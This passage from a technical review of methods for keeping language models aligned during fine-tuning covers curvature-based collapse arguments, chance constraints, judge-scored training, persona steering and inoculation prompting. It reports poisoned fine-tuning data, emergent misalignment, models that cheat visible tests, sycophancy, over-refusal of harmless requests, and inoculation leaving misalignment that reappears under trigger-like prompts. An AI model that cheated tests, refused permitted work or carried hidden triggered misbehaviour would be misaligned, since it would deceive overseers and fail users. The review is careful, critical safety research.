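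The negative result may be compatible with the good results of Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning, because safety can depend on a few directions that other abilities also use. The subspaces in the negative result came from weight changes during alignment or safety training, which cover everything the training taught. Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning recomputes its directions at each step and uses them only if there is a conflict, so it may interfere less. Neither result shows what happens in emergent misalignment, where the narrow behaviour and its side effects seem to share directions.

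### The argument from curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that steering clear of sensitive directions at the start gives only temporary protection, because curvature bends the path of training back towards them. They consider one alignment skill at a time, such as refusing harmful requests, and assume that the reference model already gives ideal answers. The alignment loss is then the average KL divergence from the reference model. For a small change in the weights $\delta = \theta - \theta_0$, it is approximately

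$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The sensitive subspace consists of the few directions with the highest curvature, and $P$ is the projection onto it. Let $g$ be the task gradient at the reference model and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss there. The argument has three conditions:

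- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The curvature is at least $\lambda$ in every direction of the sensitive subspace, and the total elsewhere is at most a small number $\epsilon$.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, so $\|Pg\| \le \epsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves, the task gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace, so $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

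If the training steps are very small, the weights after time $t$ have changed by

$$\delta(t) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

The term in $t$ has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, but the term in $t^2$ has one whose size, weighted by the curvature, is at least $\gamma t^2/2$. The alignment loss is half the square of this size, or about $\gamma^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues suggest that this growth explains why safety can seem to collapse suddenly.

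Their experiments test only parts of this theory. To check low-rank sensitivity, they estimated $F$ from gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a few directions had most of the curvature. But an estimate from 100 gradients can have curvature in at most 100 independent directions of the 4,096-dimensional space they used, so some of this concentration was unavoidable.

They also calculated an overlap score, $\delta^\top F\delta$, for small Qwen and Llama models after fine-tuning on seven datasets. A judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on bad medical advice raised its rating from 1.11 to 3.65, while training on mathematics raised it only to 1.38. The overlap score mostly distinguished the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions chosen because they damage safety, which raised the rating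 to 3.70 but did not have a clearly higher overlap score. With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harmfulness.

The score uses the change in weights after training, so it measures damage that has already happened. None of the experiments measured $\gamma$, followed the damage over time or tested a projection. The damage's growth with the fourth power of time is therefore still a prediction, and the failure of projection methods is inferred from it.

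### How far the argument reaches

The theorem describes training without correction. If an algorithm removes the component in the sensitive subspace from every step, the model can't move within that subspace, however much the task gradient turns. A fixed projection can still fail, because the sensitive directions may change as the model moves. Springer and colleagues write that a projection would have to track the changing subspace. Their proofs limit how fast the subspace can turn, but they don't show that its turning harms a model trained with projection.

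An invented model with two weights, $u$ and $x$, both starting at zero, separates the two effects. The alignment loss is a valley with a flat floor and steep sides, either straight, with loss $50x^2$, or curved, with loss $50(x - u^2/2)^2$. A task loss of $-u$ moves the model straight along $u$, while $-u - ux$ bends its path towards $x$. The fixed projection keeps $x$ at zero. The recomputed projection uses the current alignment gradient and corrects the step only when the step conflicts with that gradient. The table gives the alignment loss at $t = 0.4$, computed with very small steps.

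| What bends | Ordinary training | Fixed projection | Recomputed projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training path only | 0.33 | 0 | about 0 |
| Valley only | 0.32 | 0.32 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.0005 | 0.32 | about 0 |

When only the training path curves, ordinary training worsens alignment as Springer and colleagues predict, and a fixed projection prevents this. When only the valley of low alignment loss curves, the fixed projection does not help, because the model keeps moving along the valley's original floor. When both curve, the training path happens to follow the valley, and the fixed projection makes alignment much worse than no projection.

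The last case also satisfies all three conditions, yet the damage under ordinary training grows with the eighth power of time instead of the fourth. The conditions therefore don't guarantee the predicted growth. The proof has a gap because Springer and colleagues drop an error term proportional to $t^3$. At $t = 0.1$, $t^3$ is ten times as large as $t^4$, so this term could cancel the predicted damage. Their mechanism isn't inevitable, but it may still be common in real models.

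A recomputed projection works better in theory. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* bounds the total rise in the alignment loss by a multiple of the step size times the fall in the task loss, plus a noise term. The bound assumes plain gradient descent and an exact projection at every step. Smaller steps also reduce the alignment loss in the curved valley. If only the valley bends, training with a recomputed projection ends with an alignment loss of about 0.02 for steps of 0.1 and about 0.0002 for steps of 0.01.

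A recomputed projection reacts late. If the reference model is already optimal for alignment, the average alignment gradient there is zero, so the algorithm does not correct the first step. The same happens with a KL divergence from the reference model, because its gradient always starts at zero. In the curved valley, the algorithm detects a conflict only after the model has left the floor, and then moves the model parallel to the floor without returning it there.

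A written refusal usually gives a gradient from the start, but part of that gradient concerns the wording rather than the decision to refuse, so it is an imperfect warning. In the Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning experiments, the gradient was good enough to keep the rate of harmful answers near zero during longer training. This is evidence that collapse can be avoided, at least for refusals.

Projection alone also does not reverse earlier damage to alignment, unless the task gradient happens to improve alignment. To repair the damage, a developer has to train on the alignment loss as well, either by adding its gradient to each step or by raising a multiplier on that loss while it is above the tolerance.

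## Should the constraint hold on average or in nearly every case?

Most constraints described so far limit an average, so a model can satisfy them while getting much worse on a few prompts. A developer can instead require every alignment example to stay within a tolerance, or allow only a small share to exceed it. Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share and correct each training step to keep the model within that limit.

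### How an average hides failures

Suppose a developer tracks 100 alignment prompts. Fine-tuning raises the loss on 8 of them by 1.0 and leaves the other 92 unchanged. The average rise is 0.08, which is within a limit of 0.1. But a rise of 1.0 means the probability of the good answer has fallen by 63% on those 8 prompts.

When a constraint only has to hold on average, improvements on some prompts can hide failures on others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In Safe RLHF, for instance, a harmless answer with a cost of −10 and a harmful one with a cost of 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average cost was −6.92, far below the limit, but 23% of its answers had a positive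 cost.

Their own method, RePO, replaces the average cost with the average of $\max(C, 0)$, where $C$ is the cost of an answer. Harmless answers then contribute zero and can't offset harmful ones. The penalty weight grows whenever a batch contains a harmful answer, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls. On Llama-3.2-3B, 91.5% of RePO's answers met the cost limit, compared with 76.7% for Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B the shares were 96.1% and 90.6%. The cost model used to measure these shares had also guided the training, but GPT-4 also judged more of RePO's answers safe. RePO lowered the average cost as well, to −12.43 on Llama-3.2-3B, so a stricter limit on the average might have achieved part of the gain.

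The strictest option is to constrain every example. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) sets a maximum loss for each training example and adjusts the examples' weights during training. It reports better results on the hardest examples with little decline in average performance, including when training language models on preferences. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues against constraining every answer because training would then depend on the worst violation and become brittle. A single mislabelled alignment example could make the problem impossible to solve.

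### Limiting the share of failures

A chance constraint limits how often something may go wrong. Let $\Delta_i(\theta)$ be the rise in loss on alignment example $i$ relative to the reference model. Entesari and Fazlyab require that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest acceptable rise on one example, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that may exceed it. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the model that got worse on 8 of the 100 prompts breaks the constraint, because 8% is more than 5%. With the 300 alignment examples in the medical case, up to 15 could exceed the threshold.

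The chance constraint limits the share of examples that fail, but not how badly they fail or which ones they are. A rise of 20 on one example counts the same as a rise of 0.11, and the permitted 5% could include every example about suicide.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does take severity into account. It is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier version of RLHF that used CVaR, maximising the average reward of the worst answers rather than of all answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions another alternative, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

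### A bound that training can use

Gradient descent can't use the indicator directly. A small change in the weights usually leaves the number of failures the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the indicator with a function $\phi$ that is never below it:

$$c(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\bigl(\Delta_i(\theta)-\tau\bigr) - \alpha \le 0, \qquad \phi(z) = \max(1+\beta z,\, 0).$$

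Because $\phi$ is at least 1 for every example above the threshold, its average is at least the share of failures. Any model with $c(\theta) \le 0$ therefore satisfies the chance constraint, but the reverse isn't true. The number $\beta$ sets the slope of the ramp. Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential version, $\phi(z) = e^{\beta z}$, which grows much faster for large failures. With $\beta = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a rise of 1.0 counts as 10 on the ramp and about 8,100 on the exponential.

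Their main experiments use the ramp with $\beta = 10$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. For these values, $1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1)$ is simply $10\Delta_i$, so the constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta_i,\, 0) \le 0.005.$$

This is a very strict limit on an average in which improvements count as zero. The threshold no longer appears, and every example whose loss has risen at all gets the same weight in the gradient, whether the rise was 0.01 or 3.

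*Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015) describes the ramp as the best convex upper bound on the indicator, provided its slope is also optimised. Choosing the slope that minimises the bound turns the constraint into a limit on CVaR. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 prompts, the average of the five largest rises must then be at most $\tau$. The table compares the constraints on four invented models.

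| Change on 100 prompts | Average rise (limit 0.1) | Share above 0.1 (limit 5%) | Average of ramp, β = 10 (limit 0.05) | Average of worst five (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 worsen by 1.0 | 0.08, passes | 8%, fails | 0.8, fails | 1.0, fails |
| 1 worsens by 1.0 | 0.01, passes | 1%, passes | 0.1, fails | 0.2, fails |
| All worsen by 0.08 | 0.08, passes | 0%, passes | 0.8, fails | 0.08, passes |
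| 4 worsen by 20 | 0.8, fails | 4%, passes | 8, fails | 16, fails |

A single prompt that worsens by 1.0 breaks the ramp constraint, although the chance constraint would allow five such prompts. Optimising the slope doesn't help there, but it does help when all the prompts worsen slightly. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that even the CVaR version is often too conservative in practice. According to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a CVaR limit estimated from a sample may not guarantee that the original constraint holds.

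A poorly chosen slope can also cause the reference model to violate the constraint. Its $\Delta_i$ are all zero, so with $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$ each example contributes 0.9, far above the limit of 0.05. The model would have to improve on the alignment data to satisfy the constraint. In a test on Qwen-3.5-4B, this setting led to slightly less harm than $\beta = 10$ (30.3% against 32.0%), perhaps because it amounts to extra alignment training.

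*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) warns that replacing a count with a smooth substitute can constrain a model too much or too little. The proposed method uses the substitute only to update the weights, because that step requires a gradient, and updates the multiplier from the true number of failures. The multiplier would then fall when one prompt in 100 fails and rise when eight do.

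### Correcting a step near the limit

Entesari and Fazlyab enforce the constraint with a correction from control theory, where engineers use "barrier functions" to keep a machine inside a safe region. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, had already applied these functions to general optimisation problems. They wanted an algorithm that would return a permitted solution whenever someone stopped it.

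Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $a$ the gradient of the constraint value $c(\theta)$. Ordinary training moves in the direction $-g$. The corrected direction $s$ is the closest one to it that doesn't approach the limit too fast:

$$\min_s\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s+g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle a, s\rangle \le -\kappa\, c(\theta).$$

The left side of the condition is the rate at which $c$ rises. When the model is far inside the limit, $c$ is well below zero and may rise quickly. As $c$ approaches zero, the permitted rate does too. The gain $\kappa$ sets how much of the remaining room the model may use at once. The solution is

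$$s = -g - \lambda a, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa\, c(\theta) - \langle a, g\rangle}{\|a\|^2}\right).$$

Suppose the task gradient is $(2, 1)$, the constraint gradient is $(-1, 1)$, the constraint value $c$ is −0.2 and the gain is 1. An ordinary step in the direction $(-2, -1)$ would raise $c$ at a rate of 1, but the permitted rate is 0.2. The multiplier is therefore $(-0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.4$, and the corrected direction is $(-1.6, -1.4)$. A step of size 0.1 raises $c$ from −0.2 to about −0.18. Ordinary gradient projection would allow no rise in $c$ and give the direction $(-1.5, -1.5)$.

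If the model had already broken the limit, with $c = 0.2$, the multiplier would be 0.6 and the direction would be $(-1.4, -1.6)$. A step in this direction lowers $c$, so the correction can repair a violation, which projection alone can't do.

Allibhoy and Cortés prove that the correction approaches ordinary projection at the boundary when the gain is very large, and that a model that starts within the limit stays there. This guarantee assumes continuous movement and exact gradients, but Entesari and Fazlyab take discrete steps and estimate the constraint from only ten alignment examples at a time. If 8% of the examples had worsened by more than the threshold, 43% of these batches would contain none of them. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a small safety margin to the estimated constraint, which makes violations less likely but doesn't restore the guarantee.

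They also set the gain to the inverse of the learning rate, which is 100,000. For plain gradient descent, this means the predicted constraint value after each step must be at most zero. A batch with $c = 0.05$ would require $c$ to fall at a rate of 5,000, so the correction probably overwhelms the task gradient on that step. The experiments used AdamW, so the prediction no longer matches the actual change to the weights.

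### Experiments with poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained each model on their 5,000 safe pairs from BeaverTails and used the resulting "aligned" version as the reference. They then fine-tuned that version on 1,000 task examples, after replacing half of them with harmful requests and harmful answers. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They used the same 5,000 safe pairs for the constraint, so there were five times as many alignment examples as task examples, a far larger proportion than Azarbal and colleagues allowed.

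A classifier measured harm in the models' answers to 700 new harmful prompts. The table gives averages over three runs on Qwen-3.5-4B with GSM8K.

| Method | How it works | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Vaccine | Perturbs activations during alignment training to make safety more robust | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| Booster | Simulates harmful training during alignment and penalises its effect | 71.5% | 42.7% |
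| Lisa | Alternates task and alignment training, staying near the aligned weights | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SaLoRA | Removes a fixed safety direction from each task gradient | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| SafeGrad | Removes conflicts with the gradient of a KL penalty | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | Penalises weight changes outside the alignment direction | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the weight changes after training | 35.8% | 13.5% |
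| Chance constraint | Corrects each step near the limit | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The chance-constrained model gave about as few harmful answers as the models trained with AsFT and Safe LoRA, and it was about twice as accurate. But its accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In a separate comparison on the same model and task, chance-constrained training led to only 14.0% of the problems being solved, about the same as the other two methods.

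SafeGrad was more accurate than the chance constraint but gave more harmful answers, and this trade-off looks better when less of the data is poisoned. When 5% of the task examples were harmful, SafeGrad had 41.5% harmful answers and 62.3% accuracy, compared with 38.6% and 39.5% for the chance constraint. A developer's choice between them would depend on how much a three-point difference in harmful answers matters.

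The results were better on the two classification tasks. On SST-2 with Qwen-3.5-4B, harm stayed between 31% and 34% as the poisoned share rose from 5% to 50%, while harm under plain fine-tuning rose from 43% to 55%. Accuracy remained about 96%, slightly below plain fine-tuning. On SST-2 with Qwen-3.5-9B, however, AsFT and Safe LoRA both had slightly less harm and slightly higher accuracy than Entesari and Fazlyab's method. Safe LoRA also had less harm on the other two tasks with that model, but lower accuracy. Entesari and Fazlyab's claim that their method consistently outperforms the others is therefore too strong.

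The correction requires a second gradient at every step, which roughly doubles the training time. SafeGrad took 2.4 times as long as plain fine-tuning and AsFT 3.7 times. A primal-dual version of the same constraint avoids the separate gradient calculation. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of the step correction's on all three tasks, but it gave harmful answers more often on GSM8K (38.0% against 30.3%) and AG News (34.6% against 32.4%).

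### A poor standard to preserve

The constraint limits how much worse a model can get than its "aligned" version, so its usefulness depends on how good that version is. In two of the three models, the initial safety training had increased harm. The table shows each model before safety training, after it, and after constrained fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Model | Harm, original | Harm, "aligned" | Harm, fine-tuned | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, "aligned" | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
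|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 28.0% | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 54.8% | 38.0% | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 18.5% | 17.5% | 26.8% |

The method kept harm close to the reference level in all three models, as intended. But for Qwen-3.5-9B, the complete procedure produced a model that was more harmful and worse at mathematics than the original. The safe pairs may have taught the models a new style of answering that weakened the refusals they already had. A developer could have used the original instruct model as the reference instead.

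Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a better reference, made with Antibody, which protects a model during both alignment and fine-tuning. Antibody's alignment stage reduced harm in Qwen-3.5-4B to 20.4%. Constrained fine-tuning on SST-2 then raised it to 37.8%, compared with 27.3% after Antibody's own fine-tuning stage. On GSM8K, harm rose less with constrained fine-tuning (to 34.7%) than with Antibody's (to 51.9%). Across all three models and tasks, constrained fine-tuning raised harm by 12 to 22 percentage points from the Antibody reference.

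Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on the safe pairs doesn't capture all the safety that Antibody adds. They also hadn't retuned the threshold for the new reference.

### Did limiting the share make the difference?

The experiments don't compare the chance constraint with a limit on the average using the same data and step correction. The primal-dual version doesn't provide this comparison, because it keeps the chance constraint and changes how training enforces it. The other methods differ in many ways, and several use less alignment data during fine-tuning or none. The good results could therefore come from 5,000 alignment examples and a very strict limit, even if counting failures gives no advantage.

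Entesari and Fazlyab also don't report what share of the alignment examples ended up above the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the final models satisfied the chance constraint, or by what margin.

Changing the permitted share had little effect. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, harm was 31.3% when 1% of the examples could exceed the threshold and 31.4% when 20% could. Entesari and Fazlyab take this as a sign that the method is robust, but if the permitted share controlled the amount of damage, a twentyfold increase should have allowed more harm. A likely reason is that even the loosest setting was strict. With the ramp slope and threshold they used, raising the share from 1% to 20% only raises the limit on the average worsening from 0.001 to 0.02.

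## What if alignment can be judged or described but not demonstrated?

A developer who has no good answers for the model to imitate may still be able to recognise bad ones, describe the unwanted trait in words, or locate it in the model's internal activity. The developer can add a judge's score of the model's answers to the training objective, or use the trait's description or location to change the conditions under which the model trains.

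### Training on a judge's score

Bhatt and colleagues, whose constraint limits how far a judge's score $F$ for the model's own answers may fall short of 1 on average, call their method AWARE. In its Lagrangian form, the problem is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[1 - F(x, y, \hat y)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

The developer fixes $\lambda$ in advance, so the tolerance has no effect on training, as with any fixed penalty.

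The judge returns only a number, so training can't trace the score back through the judge to find out how the answer should change. AWARE therefore uses the policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[F] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x,y,\hat y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\bigr].$$

The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Bhatt and colleagues sample four answers and replace each score $u_i$ with an advantage, $A_i = (u_i - \bar u)/s$, where $\bar u$ is the mean of the four scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the first two answers become more likely and the other two less likely.

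An advantage only compares an answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. If all four answers are harmful and score 0.05, every advantage is zero and the judge has no influence, although this is when the model most needs correcting. Scores of 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then reinforces the least bad of four harmful answers more strongly than it reinforced the good answers in the first example.

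AWARE has two further parts. The first is a gate $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between task and judge separately for each prompt. The gradient for one prompt is

$$-(1-\beta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda\beta\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat y_i \mid x).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a gate of 0.8 gives the judge's part four times the weight of the task part, and a gate of 0.2 gives it a quarter of the task part's weight. The gate should be high when the four scores are low or vary widely, and fall as the model becomes reliably aligned. In tests with a fixed weight instead of a gate, $\lambda = 0.1$ left the model harmful and $\lambda = 10$ made training unstable.

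However, the published formula for the gate can't be right. With the reported settings it is $(1 - 3e^{-\sigma})(1 - \mu^2)$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5. That makes the first factor negative, so the gate would always be zero. The paper's plots show a gate that starts high and declines, so the experiments must have used a different formula or different settings.

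The second part is abstention. If the mean score is below 0.3 and the standard deviation below 0.15, AWARE replaces the answer in the training data with a refusal and trains the model to imitate it. The judge writes an instruction for a refusal that suits the prompt. The method therefore relies on demonstrations for these prompts, but the developer doesn't have to collect them.

### What the judge achieved

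Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and mixed in varying shares of harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to a separate set of harmful requests and a judge's score for answer quality on the task. DPO-C penalises drift from an aligned model, mainly in the first five tokens of an answer.

| Method | Harm, no harmful data added | Harm, 10% harmful data | Harm, 40% harmful data | Task score, 10% harmful data |
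|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.5 | 92.5 | 96.5 | 74.2 |
| Lisa | 34.2 | 58.5 | 73.8 | 65.3 |
| DPO-C | 18.5 | 52.3 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| AWARE | 22.3 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 76.3 |

AWARE did much better than the other methods when the data contained harmful examples, without reducing the quality of the answers. On Qwen-2.5-7B with 10% harmful data, it cut harmful answers from 91.7% to 20.5%.

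Abstention accounts for more than half of the improvement. In another set of runs with 10% harmful data, the rate of harmful answers was 65.2% without abstention and 33.7% with it. Abstaining more readily, whenever the mean score was below 0.6, cut the rate to 5.8%, but the task score fell from 75.2 to 52.1 because the model also refused harmless requests.

The judge didn't have to be very accurate. With a one-billion-parameter judge that classified only 64.5% of labelled examples correctly, 37.3% of answers were harmful, compared with 33.7% with a judge that classified 79.2% correctly. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to the gate, which treats disagreement among the scores as uncertainty.

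A different judge can protect a different property. With a judge of factual accuracy, AWARE cut a three-billion-parameter Llama model's invented answers from 31.2% to 12.5% and raised its truthful ones from 36.7% to 50.3%. The rest were refusals, which rose only from about 32% to 37%, so the drop in invented answers didn't come just from the model declining to answer more often.

The constraint is an average over the task prompts, so by itself it doesn't limit behaviour on other prompts. Even so, some protection spread beyond the task, as AWARE reduced harmful answers from 71.5% to 22.3% with no harmful examples added. But the test measured refusals, which spread more easily than other aligned behaviour.

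A developer could also apply the judge to a set $A$ of alignment prompts, averaging over these instead of the task prompts. In the medical example, the developer would use it to judge answers to non-medical questions while the model trains on bad medical advice. This would need prompts but no good answers, and would avoid penalising the narrow behaviour. Each prompt would require four sampled answers and a call to the judge. Bhatt and colleagues did not try this.

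### Steering towards the trait during training

A developer who can describe the unwanted trait can use the description to find a direction in the model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced such directions in 2025 as "persona vectors". Kaczér and colleagues describe the procedure for an "evil" trait. The model answers the same questions under a system prompt that asks it to be evil and under one that asks it to be helpful. A judge keeps the questions where both prompts had the intended effect. Let $h^l_+(q_i)$ and $h^l_-(q_i)$ be the average activations at layer $l$ while the model writes its evil and its helpful answer to question $q_i$. The persona vector is the difference of their means:

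$$e^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^l_+(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^l_-(q_i).$$

Preventive steering adds this vector to the activations while the model trains on the task data:

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + \alpha\, e^l.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

Adding a trait's vector during training can keep the model from acquiring that trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model then doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data. Kaczér and colleagues describe a stronger effect, in which training shifts the weights away from the trait to compensate for the added vector.

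A one-number example shows how both can be true. Suppose the model fits the harmful data best when its activations have moved 3 units along the persona vector, so ordinary training moves them by 3. If the developer adds 2 units during training and removes them at deployment, training supplies only the remaining 1, and the deployed model keeps that 1 unit of the trait. Adding 3 leaves nothing to learn in this direction. Adding 5 makes training move the activations back by 2, so the deployed model has moved 2 units in the opposite direction. The amount added matters as much as a penalty weight does, and the developer has no formula for choosing it.

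The steering in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) looks too weak. Fine-tuning on data that showed an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination, raised the trait's frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventive steering only partially suppressed the trait, though the answers remained coherent. Each result comes from a single run at a few strengths, so we can't tell from these results how well a carefully chosen strength would work.

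Steering can also fail by removing too much. If a model needs the evil direction to give bad medical advice but never learned to produce it, the model will give bad advice less often once the developer stops adding the vector. Kaczér and colleagues found that steering weakened the narrow behaviour.

### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. The developer adds an instruction $s$ to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, trains on the same answers as before, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The training loss is

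$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid s, x),$$

while users get answers from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$. Two teams published the idea under the same name in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered general questions in English, often in capitals, though it used capitals less than after ordinary fine-tuning. A small Qwen model did not show this reduction.

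Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. If the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's score is −0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the slope is only −0.1. The instruction doesn't help the model predict the capital letters, so training still pushes the model strongly to learn them.

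The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes in art and music. Tan and colleagues found that the models still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction, although Kaczér and colleagues saw it weaken in their own models.

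Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on the divisor example, where the user is always right in the training data. They added instructions such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Most of these instructions made the small Gemma model less sycophantic about divisors and other subjects. Most also lowered its accuracy on divisors slightly and raised it on modulo operations. This is nearly what the developer wants, and it required no corrections of false claims.

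In another experiment, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained entirely on code that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than the original model. It had apparently learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without adopting the cheating.

The wording matters a great deal. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the instruction about the user's solution made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly each candidate instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model, and choosing the strongest. This measure's correlation with success at inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the Qwen model that learned to cheat, the measure was not useful because the original model ignored all the instructions.

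Inoculation instructions did little harm when added to clean data, which is useful for a developer who isn't sure whether the data teaches the trait. But inoculation made some models more willing to misbehave on request, and early tests suggested that its protection weakens with longer training.

### Misalignment that waits for a trigger

Inoculation may hide a trait instead of preventing it. During training, the trait appears only alongside the instruction, so the model can learn to show it whenever it sees something like that instruction.

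Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then asked it the usual general questions under other system prompts. The model gave misaligned answers even under harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and a version trained on secure code did not.

A second experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life and shared a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. The team then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters",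 brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

These findings also change how to interpret the educational control in the original work on emergent misalignment, where users asked for insecure code for teaching. That request works much like an inoculation prompt, and the resulting models had seemed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the test question included a similar educational note, and almost none when it didn't. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

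Training on the model's own answers reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When they used that prompt again in testing, 11.6% of the answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. They found no misalignment under prompts that were merely similar. But the benefit didn't carry over to every model they tried.

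The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* raises the related objection that a model may tie everything it learns to the training instruction, including the skill the developer wants. The unwanted trait then disappears when the model is used without that instruction, partly because all the training has less effect. This would explain why inoculating against Spanish also reduced capital letters in GPT-4.1. In the post's experiments, varying the instruction's wording across training examples restored more of the wanted trait, but also more of the unwanted one.

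This can't be the whole explanation. Wichers and colleagues also tried irrelevant instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", which should tie the training to a prompt just as well. These instructions worked much less well than ones that asked for the unwanted behaviour.

### Removing chosen directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the opposite approach to steering. The developer picks directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts and removes them while the model trains. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the model computes with

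$$\tilde h = h - VV^\top h$$

in place of $h$. If the only chosen direction is $(1, 0)$, the activations $(3, 2)$ become $(0, 2)$.

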